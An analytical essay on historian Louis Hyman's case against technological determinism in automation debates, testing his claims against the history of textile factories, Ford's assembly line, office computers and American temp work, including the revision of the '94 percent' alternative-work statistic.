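# Louis Hyman's case against technological determinism in debates on automation and AI jobs

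## Who is Louis Hyman, and what does he claim about technology and work?

Louis Hyman is an American historian who studies work and business and holds a chair in political economy at Johns Hopkins University. He argues that how machines affect workers depends on how managers, institutions and law organise work. He opposes technological determinism, the view that technology fixes how work and society develop and leaves little to human decisions.

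The argument matters because fear of machines at work keeps coming back. In early industrial England, the Luddites destroyed power looms. During the Depression, President Roosevelt and others worried about technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than new work appears, and some people called for a "science holiday". The worry grew again after the 2008 financial collapse, as Dane Kennedy recounted for the American Historical Association (2017).

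Hyman earned a degree in history and mathematics at Columbia and a doctorate in American history at Harvard, and he worked for the consulting firm McKinsey. His first two books, *Debtor Nation* (2011) and *Borrow* (2012), are histories of personal debt. He then taught at the ILR School, Cornell University's school of industrial and labour relations, and directed its Institute for Workplace Studies in New York, according to Harvard University's *Louis Hyman*. While at Cornell he published *Temp* (Hyman, 2018), the basis for most of his public argument about technology. The book traces insecure work in the United States to deliberate decisions that consultants and chief executives made long before smartphones. Hyman's own time as a consultant gives him some inside knowledge of this history.

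### Strong and weak determinism

Karl Marx started the modern debate over technological determinism by remarking that the hand-mill goes with a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill with one of industrial capitalists. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) collects thirteen essays on how far that is true. Read literally, Marx's remark is strong determinism, in which the machine determines the society. *Technological determinism* (Ungvarsky, 2024) describes "hard" determinists as seeing technology as an independent and uncontrollable force, and "soft" determinists as allowing human agency some part in shaping its effects.

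In the weak form of technological determinism, the machine narrows the options and society picks among them. *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives two examples: a country can choose nuclear or solar power, and a factory can choose an assembly line or quality circles, which are small groups of workers who meet to solve production problems. One good case of the same machine leading to two different outcomes is enough to refute the strong form, but the weak form is much harder to refute because almost everyone accepts some version of it. People disagree about how much the machine narrows the options.

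Academic specialists mostly favour "social shaping", the idea that society forms technology at least as much as the reverse. Public discussion tends to treat technology as the driving force, as *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2026) complains. Its main example is an October 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders treated it as agreed that AI would transform the country. But Sanders also called for a 32-hour week and higher taxes on the wealthy to change the result, which a strong determinist would think pointless. People often use "determinism" more loosely than its definition allows.

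### The charge against Carl Benedikt Frey

The best-known recent accusation of determinism is loose in the same way. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, made his name with a 2013 paper, written with the computer scientist Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. His book *The Technology Trap* (2019) sets that forecast in a long history. Frey distinguishes enabling technologies, which let workers produce more in the same job, from replacing technologies, which do the job instead. The typewriter was an enabling technology for clerks, while the cash machine replaced many bank tellers.

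On his account, machines that replaced workers dominated the British Industrial Revolution. Output per worker grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real weekly wages rose by 12 percent. Machines that enabled workers dominated the first part of the twentieth century, above all in the electrified factory, and wages kept pace. Since the 1980s, computers have again replaced workers.

A 2019 review in the Stanford Social Innovation Review found "a strong technological determinism" in Frey's account. The reviewer objected that Frey portrays the Luddites as enemies of machinery, when Kevin Binfield, who edited their writings, has shown that they opposed manufacturers who used machines to undercut standard labour practices. The reviewer also objected that Frey treats the mass replacement of people by AI as inevitable. This second objection is about a forecast, which someone can make confidently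 without a theory of what drives history.

The charge is unfair to the book as a whole. Frey's stated premise, which a reviewer for the LSE quotes, is that whether workers lose their jobs to robots depends on "the societal distribution of political power". His evidence fits this premise. For centuries guilds kept out inventions that threatened their members, and Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna. In Britain a commercial class with influence in Parliament wanted the machines, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1769. No strong determinist could accept that rulers had this much control over whether technology spread. Frey has since gone further. In Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, a podcast about his later book *How Progress Ends*, he discusses how entrenched institutions can stall or even reverse technological progress.

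A narrower charge does hold, because in Frey's history politics decides whether a machine is adopted, but the type of machine explains most of what happens afterward. FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers* (2020), a review from a progressive European think tank, makes this point well. Frey credits the rising wages of the twentieth century mainly to technology and blames computers for most of what went wrong after 1980, with little room for deregulation, shrinking unions or the growing power of finance. The reviewer also cites a remark by the historian Jane Humphries, which Frey himself quotes, that early manufacturers knew the advantage of inventing in ways that bypassed skilled artisans. If so, the machines were "replacing" partly because the people who paid for them wanted them to be.

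The National Interest's *The Technology Trap* adds the objection that farm machinery replaced labour on a huge scale during Frey's supposedly enabling era. By some estimates, the share of US workers on farms fell from 64 percent in 1850 to 18.3 percent in 1929. The effect of a replacing machine seems to depend a good deal on what other work is open to the people it displaces.

Frey is best read as a weak determinist who thinks the range of outcomes is fairly narrow once a machine is in use. Hyman thinks the range is wide, and he explains the same two periods differently. In a 2018 podcast interview, WhoWhatWhy's *Temp Work*, he credited the security of the post-war decades to labour leaders, business leaders, politicians and citizens' groups who made capitalism work for more people. He attributed the later insecurity to the reorganisation of the corporation.

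### Three claims in one essay

Hyman states his full view most briefly in *It's Not Technology That's Disrupting Our Jobs*, an essay he adapted from *Temp* and published in The New York Times in August 2018. "Technology does not usually drive social change," he writes. People first decide how to organise their world, and "only later does technology swoop in, accelerating and consolidating those changes." The essay combines three claims, about order, delay and choice. It helps to consider them separately, because any one could be true while the others are false.

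Hyman argues that employers reorganise work first, and technology then speeds up the change and fixes it in place. His historical example is the "industrious revolution", a name historians give to changes in work before industrialisation. Hyman uses it for the gathering of textile workers under one roof before the power loom. He says this gathering had to come first, because a power loom would have been no use to farmers weaving at home.

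Historians can check the dates, but the causal claim is harder to check because one thing can come before another without causing it, and because "accelerating" is a broad term. Suppose a few hundred workshops had brought workers together to work by hand, and thousands of steam-powered factories followed. Hyman could cite this sequence for how the change began, and a determinist could cite it for how large the change became.

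Hyman says that corporations could have replaced permanent staff with temporary workers years before they did. An app is an easy way to hire a temp, but he doubts that it is much easier than a telephone was in 1950. When the temp agency Manpower tried to sell companies on replacing their whole workforces, few accepted. If firms turned down a cheaper method when it was available, its existence alone cannot explain why they adopted it later.

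This is a good argument against strong determinism but a less effective one against the weak form. Hyman rightly puts "technology" in quotation marks here, since temp work is a way of arranging people and needs little more than a telephone. Computers might still have made temp work cheaper to run on a large scale, in which case the delay was partly due to a lack of better tools.

Hyman's most politically important claim is that job security depends on "a collection of decisions by corporations and policymakers." The natural way to test this is to compare firms or countries that use the same technology under different rules. Large differences in job security between them would support the claim, while convergence despite the different rules would count against it.

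Hyman's claim about choice makes more sense for whole societies than for individual executives. He told WhoWhatWhy that executives are under constant pressure to cut the number of formal employees, because investors value a company less the more full-time staff it has. That leaves an executive little choice, but a society can change how investors value companies, what business schools teach and what the law requires.

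Hyman argues in the essay that technology does not *usually* drive social change, but that the nature of work *always* remains a matter of social choice. The first claim allows exceptions, so a single case of technology driving social change would not refute it. However, a handful of historical cases cannot show what is usual, and Hyman gives no rule for recognising an exception in advance, which matters for what he has said about AI since 2023. He does not separately defend the second claim, even though it allows no exceptions.

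Hyman made the point more modestly in *The Future of Work*, an earlier essay for the magazine *Pacific Standard*, where he wrote that reorganising people matters "as much as, if not more than, the new machines". That version is easier to defend and gives technology a much larger role.

### The 2017 congressional briefing

Nine months before the *Times* essay, Hyman sounded much more impressed by machines. On 13 November 2017 he spoke at a Capitol Hill briefing on automation and the workforce, alongside the historians Amy Bix and Jonathan Coopersmith. The audience included Bill Foster, the only PhD physicist in Congress, according to *Congressional briefing, “Automation and the Workforce” to be broadcast on CSPAN3* (Juhnke, 2017).

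Kennedy, who moderated, reported for the American Historical Association that no one on the panel argued more forcefully than Hyman that the present changes were unprecedented. Hyman said that the digital revolution was bringing about a "great transition", as profound as the move from farming to industry. He told the audience not to romanticise factory and mine work, because it is repetitive and dehumanising and makes people work like robots. He argued that robots might as well do these jobs and leave people free for more creative work. He also thought digital platforms could give freelancers back some of the independence that American farmers once had, an idea that Kennedy called "a romantic distortion of the past". Hyman called for a 21st-century New Deal to protect freelancers from the risks of their work.

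Hyman accepts that digital technology is powerful and will take over existing jobs. In August 2018 he again made this point, telling WhoWhatWhy that AI able to recognise patterns and act on them would be a source of tremendous productivity and that there would be "less work to do". He said that what happens to the people who used to do that work is a political and business choice.

The two sets of statements are consistent on choice. The handout that the American Historical Association (2017) published for the briefing warns that an economy of independent workers will not "naturally" be better for everybody and depends on specific policy choices. In the 2018 interview, Hyman said that technology "creates possibilities, but it doesn't determine the course", which sums up his position in both years. This is also very close to the weak determinism of the lecture notes, though he would probably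 not welcome the label.

The handout and the *Times* essay fit less well on whether technology or the change in work came first. According to the handout, technology has "transformed the employer-employee relationship" in recent decades. In the essay, Hyman says nearly the opposite: that relationship had been breaking down since the 1970s, and Uber is "a symptom, not a cause." The handout served three speakers and Kennedy's account is mostly paraphrase, which may explain some of the difference. But the difference also appears in Hyman's own words. In the interview he said that insecure work is "not actually tied to technology", and a few minutes later that individuals can now do without a corporation "because of the internet". He tends to credit technology for the freedom in the new economy and blame managers for the fear. That could be right, but it needs an argument, and he doesn't give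 one in the interview or the essay.

His tone about gig work also changed. The briefing stressed its promise, whereas in the *Times* he wrote that for the vast majority of workers the freedom it offers is "just the freedom to be afraid". He added, however, that he was neither for nor against temporary work as such.

### What he would do about it

Hyman argues that insecurity is a choice, and in The New York Times he names three policies that others had proposed. Portable benefits would follow a worker from job to job, a universal basic income would pay everyone a regular sum, and worker reclassification would give people now treated as contractors the legal status of employees. He does not choose among them, and says the important thing is to remember "we do have a choice."

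Of these options, reclassification tries to restore the standard job, while portable benefits and a basic income make it easier to live without one. Elsewhere Hyman leans clearly towards the second approach. He told WhoWhatWhy that health care and retirement should be separated from the employer, and that *Temp* sets out both a conservative and a liberal way to do this.

In the *Pacific Standard* essay, Hyman proposed moving the tax benefits for home ownership, about $175 billion a year, into a safety net for flexible workers, and making small-business loans as easy for banks to resell as mortgages. His model was the Homestead Act, the nineteenth-century law that gave farmland to citizens. He repeated the comparison at a 2017 forum for members of Congress, where he called for federal policy that would channel capital "without spending any taxpayer dollars", according to the New Democrat Coalition's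 *New Dems Tackle the Future of Work*. Reclassification fits badly with these proposals, because he urges Americans in the same essay to stop "propping up a world of security that is tied to a job".

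## Did organisation matter more than machines, from the factory to the office computer?

Hyman uses the textile factory, Ford's assembly line and the office computer to support his claim that people reorganise work before machines transform it. The textile example comes from his 2018 essay in The New York Times. He repeated it in 2023, with the steam engine in place of the power loom, and added the other two in *It's Not the End of Work. It's the End of Boring Work*, an essay mainly about ChatGPT. All three examples are good evidence that a machine achieves little until someone arranges work to suit it, but much weaker evidence that the new arrangement comes first.

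### The industrious revolution

In what Hyman calls the industrious revolution, independent farmers who had spun and woven at home became employees in a shared workplace. Their employers could now divide the labour and supervise it. The workers lost control over how they worked and received a wage instead of a share of the profits.

The historians who made the term known mean something else by it. Akira Hayami coined it in his work on Japan, and Jan de Vries, an economic historian at Berkeley, applied it to Europe. In *The Industrial Revolution and the Industrious Revolution*, de Vries (1994) described a change inside the household in which families, especially wives and children, did more work for money so that they could buy more. Allen and Weisdorf, who study the length of the working year, list tea, sugar, books and clocks among the new purchases. In *The modern consumer, the household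 and the market*, de Vries (2011) defines the change as households selling more of what they produced and buying more of what they consumed. He dates it to about a century before the new factories.

De Vries agrees with Hyman that work changed before the machines came. But in de Vries's account, families chose to work harder for things they wanted, and no employer had to bring them together in one place. Their busy households were closer to the way of working that Hyman's manufacturers replaced than to the one they created.

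Hyman's "independent farmers" were also less independent than he suggests. Many worked under the putting-out system, in which merchants supplied materials to households that spun or wove at home. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, points out that merchants often tied these households to them through debt, which made it hard to buy materials or sell their work elsewhere. Workers in other trades were similarly dependent. In 1655 the nail-makers of the West Midlands called the ironmongers who controlled their work "Egyptian Taskmasters". Conditions were better where merchants had to compete for workers, as in the Lancashire cotton trade of the mid-eighteenth century. This correction helps Hyman's wider argument, because the merchants gained their power over these workers without any new machine.

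### Why manufacturers built factories

Hyman's view of the factory resembles one made famous by the economist Stephen Marglin, who argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that factories succeeded because they gave capitalists control over the work. Marglin noted that people used the same tools in cottages and factories, such as the handloom and the spinning jenny (a small machine that spun several threads at once), so the tools could not explain the move to factories. Factory owners could make people work longer and more steadily, and could stop them from stealing materials. That made the factory profitable even if it was no better technically.

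The historian David Landes accepted that owners wanted this control but denied that wanting it was enough. In a passage that Berg quotes, he wrote that the factory succeeded through "not the wish, but the muscle: the machines and the engines." Without them, he argued, a factory could not have competed with the low cost of work done at home. Langlois explains in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory System* that home work was so cheap because rural families had spare time between farming seasons, grew some of their own food and owned their tools. The merchant could also stop placing orders when trade was slack.

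If control alone had been worth the expense, manufacturers should have opened large workshops with hand tools long before they had engines. Langlois notes that some did, when the material was especially valuable, like Spanish wool, or when quality was hard to control. But such workshops were rare at the height of the putting-out system. This supports Landes and is a problem for Hyman's argument, which depends on manufacturers having gathered workers on a large scale before the machines arrived.

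The water frame, Richard Arkwright's spinning machine of 1769, fits Hyman's view better. A replica in London's Science Museum spins well, and Berg quotes a historian who concludes from it that families could have turned small versions by hand at home. He suspects that Arkwright feared they would copy the machine, and so licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. If he is right, Arkwright's business interests did as much as the machine's design to put it in factories. But Arkwright still gathered people around a machine, so the case supports Hyman's claim that people choose how to use technology, but not his claim that work was reorganised before the machines arrived.

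Countries also adopted the same machines at very different rates. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had about 20,000 jennies and 200 mills of Arkwright's type, while France had fewer than 900 jennies and eight such mills. A strong determinist would have trouble explaining this difference, which Berg attributes largely to the social changes that the machines required.

Langlois offers a more convincing explanation than Marglin or Landes. Demand for cloth became larger and more predictable, which made it worthwhile to buy expensive equipment. Once an owner had bought it, slow or careless work cost more, so close supervision became more valuable. On this view, technology and organisation "coevolve", and neither determines the other. This explains why workshops without engines were rare and why the mills had such strict discipline.

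### The power loom and the handloom weavers

Hyman calls the gathering of workers a "necessary precondition" for the Industrial Revolution, because scattered households had no use for a power loom. Even if he is right, the loom may still have had a substantial effect of its own, since a weaving factory without power looms produces cloth only about as fast as people can weave by hand.

The power loom itself eventually raised output greatly. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, cite Landes's estimate that the early power loom was hardly faster than a handloom but by the mid-1820s was up to seven and a half times as fast. One boy minding two power looms could produce as much as fifteen cottage weavers. Factories existed at both dates, so better organisation is unlikely to account for most of the gain.

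Weaving did not follow Hyman's order of events either, because manufacturers did not gather handloom weavers together before introducing power looms. In 1788 about 60,000 people worked in British spinning factories, but the country's 108,000 handloom weavers still worked mostly at home or in small workshops, and weaving remained largely a cottage industry until around 1820. For the power looms, manufacturers built new weaving sheds and hired mainly women and children. Spinners already worked in factories, but they had moved there because of spinning machines.

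Machines also changed the lives of people whose own work nobody had reorganised. At the start of the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour. By about 1795 it took 300. Cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that 1780 to 1800 became their golden age, when by some accounts they earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. They were still working at home on the same kind of loom. But hand spinning had employed up to a fifth of the women and children in Britain, according to Schneider and Vipond (2023) in *The Past and Future of Work*. The machines destroyed this work, little replaced it, and the loss lasted at least into the 1830s.

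The weavers' good years did not last, as figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collected show. Twelve old pence made a shilling.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly earnings (old pence) | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | Very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000–250,000 | 75 (in 1830) | 100,000 (in 1833) |

Weavers' earnings, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. A weaver's weekly income bought on average 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–1825.

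Acemoglu and Johnson present this mainly as a case of automation, but the timing does not fully support them. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, and even in 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, so the power loom can hardly explain the early part of the fall in weavers' pay. Overcrowding is a more likely cause, since weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, and the number of weavers kept rising while their pay fell. The power loom explains the 1820s much better, when looms multiplied and improved while weavers' earnings fell by another quarter.

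The weavers' troubles probably helped change the mind of the economist David Ricardo. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he retracted that view in a new chapter of his *Principles*. Acemoglu and Johnson explain his original error in modern terms. Wages depend on marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker adds to output, rather than on average output per worker. When a machine takes over people's tasks, average output can rise while an extra worker adds less. Spinning machines had made weavers more useful because someone had to weave the extra yarn. The power loom created no comparable demand for the people it displaced.

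Acemoglu and Johnson combine this with the historian E.P. Thompson's emphasis on power. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832. Factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit other local employers. Workers in the cotton factories gained little from the machines they ran. Their weekly pay rose from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820, but fell by about 10 percent after inflation.

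Machinery and bargaining power both matter, so an important part of Hyman's argument is right. Acemoglu and Johnson go further than he does by arguing that people also choose what kind of machines to develop, including whether the machines replace workers or give them new tasks. Hyman usually takes the machine as given and asks what managers do with it. Berg criticises Marglin for much the same omission.

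### Ford's assembly line

Hyman notes that conveyor belts were already familiar when Henry Ford put them in his factory. Ford's innovation was to break up the making of a car into small, repetitive tasks and arrange workers to perform them. Hyman calls the breakthrough "as much organizational as technological", a more modest claim than he made in the *Times*.

According to *Paying the workers more* (2021), the time needed to produce a car fell from twelve hours to 93 minutes. But the work was tedious, and many people soon left. The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, puts labour turnover at 370 percent, so the company had to hire about 370 people a year for every 100 jobs. Ford responded in January 1914 with the five-dollar day. According to EBSCO, the minimum wage rose from $2.34 for nine hours to $5 for eight, at first only for men.

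A rough calculation shows why Ford could afford this. If the production times are hours of labour and everyone earned the minimum, labour cost $3.12 per car before the line. On the line it would have cost about 40 cents at the old wage, and it cost 97 cents at the new one. Ford had more than doubled hourly pay and still spent less than a third as much on labour for each car. The raise gave workers about a fifth of the saving, before counting the cost of the line itself.

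Economists disagree about why Ford introduced the five-dollar day. Efficiency wage theories hold that an employer can gain by paying more than the market requires, for instance because well-paid workers are less likely to quit. In *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, Raff and Summers conclude that these theories fit the case well. People queued for jobs at Ford, and productivity and profits rose. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, Raff finds various theories of this kind implausible as an explanation.

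Whatever the motive for the raise, the assembly line did not determine the wage, because Ford ran it at both rates of pay. Of the three examples, this one most clearly supports Hyman's view that what workers get depends on decisions. But the line gave Ford a reason to raise pay, because it made the job so unpleasant that keeping workers became expensive, and it saved enough money to pay for a large raise. The work was as tedious after the raise as before.

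The assembly line is harder to classify as either a machine or a way of organising people. Its moving belt sets the pace of work, which a supervisor would otherwise have to do. Schneider and Vipond trace the line's division of labour to nineteenth-century American gun-making, where advanced machines allowed semi-skilled workers to replace craftsmen. Ford's new way of dividing tasks therefore owed a good deal to earlier technology.

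### Electric motors and office computers

Hyman says that the trillions of dollars spent on computers have done "almost nothing" to make the world more productive. He is referring to the productivity paradox, the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Hyman blames the way firms use computers. He argues that office workers still treat them as typewriters or calculators because firms have never let workers use the machines to automate their own work.

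The best historical support for this explanation comes from *Computer and Dynamo*, in which Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine for generating electricity. According to History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was still little sign that electricity had made business more efficient. A steam-powered factory ran all its machinery through belts from one huge engine, and its owner had to stack the floors around that engine. At first, owners who switched to electricity kept the belts and layout and replaced only the engine.

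The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, a change that spread in the 1920s. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electricity saved energy, but its more important effect was to let industry produce more with the same labour and capital. Like the office computers Hyman describes, the motors did much less for firms that just swapped them for the old equipment.

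David, however, gives a different reason for the delay. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he says replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. The owners may have understood the new technology well and had good reason to wait. Some of the delay in reorganising offices could have an equally ordinary explanation, which would make Hyman's criticism of firms less persuasive.

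Electrification also reverses the order in Hyman's *Times* essay, in which social change usually leads and technology follows. Electric motors came first, and factories reorganised decades later in ways that a single steam engine would not have allowed. His own account of computers also puts the technology first, since firms bought the machines and then failed to reorganise. In 2023 he showed that technology and organisation depend on each other, which is well supported but differs from the claim that social change usually comes first.

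Hyman also omits the surge in American productivity from 1995 to 2004, when output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. Economists credited much of the surge to information technology, including its use in retail and wholesale trade, so "almost nothing" is too strong. The surge may still fit his explanation, because large retailers reorganised their ordering and deliveries around computers. But that would mean many firms did reorganise, and Hyman would need to explain why growth slowed again after 2004.

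## Did employers' choices or computers make American jobs less secure?

In *Temp*, Hyman makes a good case that American employers could choose how secure to make jobs. But his figure for how far insecurity had spread was much too high, and computers probably explain the loss of so many routine jobs better than he allows.

### From Manpower to McKinsey

Hyman first explains why secure jobs existed. After the Second World War, a car or aircraft factory cost so much that it took years to pay for itself. A strike could ruin the investment, and unions took advantage of this. In 1950 General Motors and the United Auto Workers signed the "Treaty of Detroit", a five-year agreement that gave workers cost-of-living raises, health insurance and retirement funds. The Nation's *What Happened to All the Good Jobs?* quotes Hyman's explanation: "whatever labor cost, it cost less than the machines going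 idle." So in his own account, expensive machinery gave workers some of their bargaining power.

Elmer Winter, a Milwaukee lawyer, founded Manpower in 1948 after he failed to find a secretary who could type a legal brief at short notice. The agency assured clients that its temps, almost all of them women, would only fill in for permanent staff who were ill or on holiday. But in a 1958 speech that Hyman recounts, Winter told executives that rising labour costs and foreign competition would soon end lifetime employment. Nearly all the Fortune 500 companies already used Manpower, yet few accepted his offer to replace their whole workforces more cheaply.

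Hyman writes in The New York Times that, with the Depression still in mind, companies cared more about the "moral compact" between employer and employee than about higher profits. This may give them too much credit, since a company with a costly factory, steady demand and a union contract had practical reasons to keep that compact, whatever it thought it owed its staff.

Those conditions weakened around 1970. Many large companies had bought businesses in unrelated industries during the 1960s. In 1969 the value of these conglomerates collapsed, and a recession followed. Investors and executives increasingly judged a company by its stock and bond prices. Management consultants, above all McKinsey, promoted the lean corporation to them, which keeps few permanent staff and brings in other workers as needed.

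The consultants were recommending working arrangements similar to their own. McKinsey asked associates to leave if they were not promoted within a few years, and in the 1960s only 17 percent of the consultants who joined after business school became partners. Those who left usually found well-paid work quickly, which a laid-off machinist could not expect. The Nation reports that 90 percent of American businesses used temps by 1988. That shows how respectable the practice had become, though the figure would include a firm that hired one temp for a week.

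Hewlett-Packard is Hyman's best example of a company that changed its approach. When orders fell in 1970, it cut hours and pay across the company to avoid layoffs. It later reorganised with McKinsey's guidance and set up an internal pool of temps called Flex Force. The 1970 cuts had spread the burden of a slump over everyone, but Flex Force put more of it on temps, who had the weakest claim to a job.

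No machine required this change. But Hewlett-Packard had grown from a maker of measuring instruments into a large computer company, and computers went out of date faster than instruments. The case shows that managers had a real choice in 1970, but it is harder to say how much choice they had later.

### Hand assembly in Silicon Valley

About 140 people, mostly immigrant women, assembled Macintosh computers at the factory Apple boasted of in 1984 as its "Highly Automated Macintosh Manufacturing Facility", where "A Machine Builds Machines." Hyman points out in Bunk's *The Undocumented Workers who Built Silicon Valley* that Detroit's car factories had more robots than Silicon Valley.

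At Ampex, a leading audio manufacturer, women grew their fingernails long because nails worked better than tongs for fitting components onto circuit boards. Temps took other parts to subcontractors, whose workers dipped them in vats of chemicals in huts with almost no ventilation. Ampex considered this work too dangerous for its regular employees. Investigators found that between 10 and 30 percent of electronics firms also subcontracted to people working at home, many of whom had no legal right to work in the country. One of the most advanced industries in the world had gone back to something like the putting-out system. A mother and her children might assemble components at the kitchen table for seven cents per component.

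This is good evidence against strong determinism, but Hyman's explanation of it supports his case less well. He writes that automation "was not an option" at Ampex because its products changed too quickly to recoup the investment in machinery. If so, rapid technical change kept people in low-paid manual work instead of replacing them, and managers did not freely choose workers over machines.

But the price of labour also matters. Suppose a machine costs $150,000 and does the work of five people, each working 2,000 hours a year, until the product changes after two years. At $4.25 an hour, the minimum wage in the early 1990s, the machine saves $85,000 in wages and loses money. At $12 an hour, it saves $240,000 and is worth buying. Even at the lower wage, it would pay for itself if the product lasted four years. Ampex may have been right about the machines, but only because labour was so cheap.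 And fast-changing products didn't require it to send its most dangerous work to unventilated huts.

### How the law kept labour cheap

This labour was cheap partly for legal reasons. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most industrial workers the right to organise but left out farm workers. Jacobin's *Just How Precarious Is the US Economy?* (2019) notes that New Deal protections largely excluded farm and domestic work, which employed many women and people of colour. It adds that the unions of that era eventually helped some of the excluded groups organise.

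Silicon Valley was then a region of orchards and canneries. After a 1938 Supreme Court ruling, the Act protected most of the region's cannery workers because their products crossed state lines, but it did not protect the people who picked the fruit. Electronics firms later recruited from this poorly paid and weakly organised workforce.

Immigration law gave employers another advantage. According to New Labor Forum's *Land of the Open Shop*, more than 130 janitors who cleaned Apple's headquarters for a contractor, Shine Maintenance, joined a union in 1990. When Shine learned of the union, it told them to prove that they were legal residents, citing a federal rule that employers must keep such records. Almost none could, and Shine dismissed them.

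Contracting also protected large companies from disputes over pay. In the early 1990s, operators on Silicon Valley's chip production lines earned as much as $11 to $14 an hour, with medical insurance. Versatronex, a contractor that assembled circuit boards, started people at $4.25 and paid some with more than fifteen years' service $7.25, without insurance. One of its main customers, the Digital Microwave Corporation, had closed its own factory the year before Versatronex's workers went on strike in 1992. The strikers asked for a union election that November, and when Versatronex closed the plant in January, Digital Microwave owed them nothing because it had never employed them.

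A company can go further and classify people as independent contractors, who do not receive employee benefits and whom unions cannot represent under federal labour law. Programmers at Microsoft sued the company for misclassifying them and won a $97 million settlement, less than half a percent of its annual revenue. Hyman calls the settlement a "bargain" for Microsoft. These rules, none of which depended on computers, explain much of why insecure labour cost less.

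### The 94 percent figure

Hyman wrote in The New York Times that 94 percent of net new jobs in the previous ten years had appeared outside traditional employment. The Nation and the Star Tribune's *Business Bookshelf* (2018) repeated this as fact. The figure came from the economists Katz and Krueger (2016) in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*. They estimated that the share of workers in alternative work arrangements (temporary, on-call, contract and freelance work) had risen from 10.7 percent in 2005 to 15.8 percent in 2015.

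The rise of five percentage points equaled 94 percent of new jobs because total employment grew so little that even a modest shift in the kinds of jobs people held was nearly as large as the growth. The figures imply that employment grew by only about 6.5 percent over the decade, which included a severe recession.

The reported rise in alternative work was mostly an error. Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, cut their estimate of it to one or two percentage points. They had compared a large official survey from 2005 with their own online survey of 2,194 people, 13.1 percent of whom held more than one job, compared with 5.2 percent in the official survey for the same month. Correcting for this alone lowered the 2015 share of workers in alternative arrangements from 15.8 to 13.7 percent. The labour market was also weaker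 in 2015 than when the government repeated its survey in 2017. In the official survey, about half the answers came from another member of the household, who may not have known the details of the worker's job.

With the same employment growth, a rise of one or two percentage points means that roughly 27 to 43 percent of net new jobs were in alternative arrangements. That is still well above their share of all jobs, but most new jobs were ordinary ones. Hyman could not have known about the revision when he wrote *Temp*. But two months before his *Times* essay appeared, the government had published its 2017 survey, which showed no increase since 2005.

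The official series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) has barely changed in almost thirty years. It is a percentage of all workers, based on each person's main job.

| Arrangement | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| On-call workers | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Temp agency workers | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
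| Workers provided by contract firms | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the four | 9.9 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.2 |

Temp agency workers, the people at the centre of Hyman's book, made up a smaller share of the workforce in 2023 than in 1995. Temp work has picked up since then. Yosif (2026) reports that temp agencies ranked second among more than 300 industries in jobs added in 2026. But he works for the agencies' trade association, the American Staffing Association, and temp hiring rises and falls so sharply with the economy that one good year is weak evidence of a trend.

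The official survey probably misses some freelance work. Tax filings that report self-employment income rose from 12.9 percent of employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016, but most of the growth came from people earning small amounts on the side. Further questioning also shows that some workers whom surveys count as employees are contractors, and including them would raise contractors to about 15 percent of all workers. The government has been revising its questions and planned to ask about app-based work over four weeks for July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Revision of Information Collection* (2026).

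Not everyone outside a standard job is insecure. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Summary* (2024), 80.3 percent of independent contractors preferred their arrangement, and 8.3 percent wanted a traditional one. Temps were worse off. Full-time temps earned a median of $818 a week, compared with $1,132 for full-time workers in traditional jobs, and 16.6 percent of temps had health insurance from their employer, compared with 54.4 percent of workers in traditional jobs. Some of the pay gap reflects the kinds of work temps do.

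### What survives without the 94 percent

Jacobin's reviewer concludes that if insecure work has not spread, its history is no reason to rethink work as a whole, and that low wages and poor benefits are the larger problem. Hyman has a reply in the book: "you don't need to replace everybody to make the rest insecure." An employee who knows that a temp could do the same job may work harder and ask for less. This is plausible but hard to test, because almost any number of temps would be compatible with it.

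The evidence on job tenure is mixed. In January 2024, half of American workers had been with their employer for at least 3.9 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024). The median was about 3.5 years in 1983, so jobs did not become shorter overall. But for men aged 45 to 54, the median fell from nearly 13 years in 1983 to under 10 in 2000. This fits Hyman's view that secure post-war jobs went mainly to white men in industry, who therefore had the most to lose.

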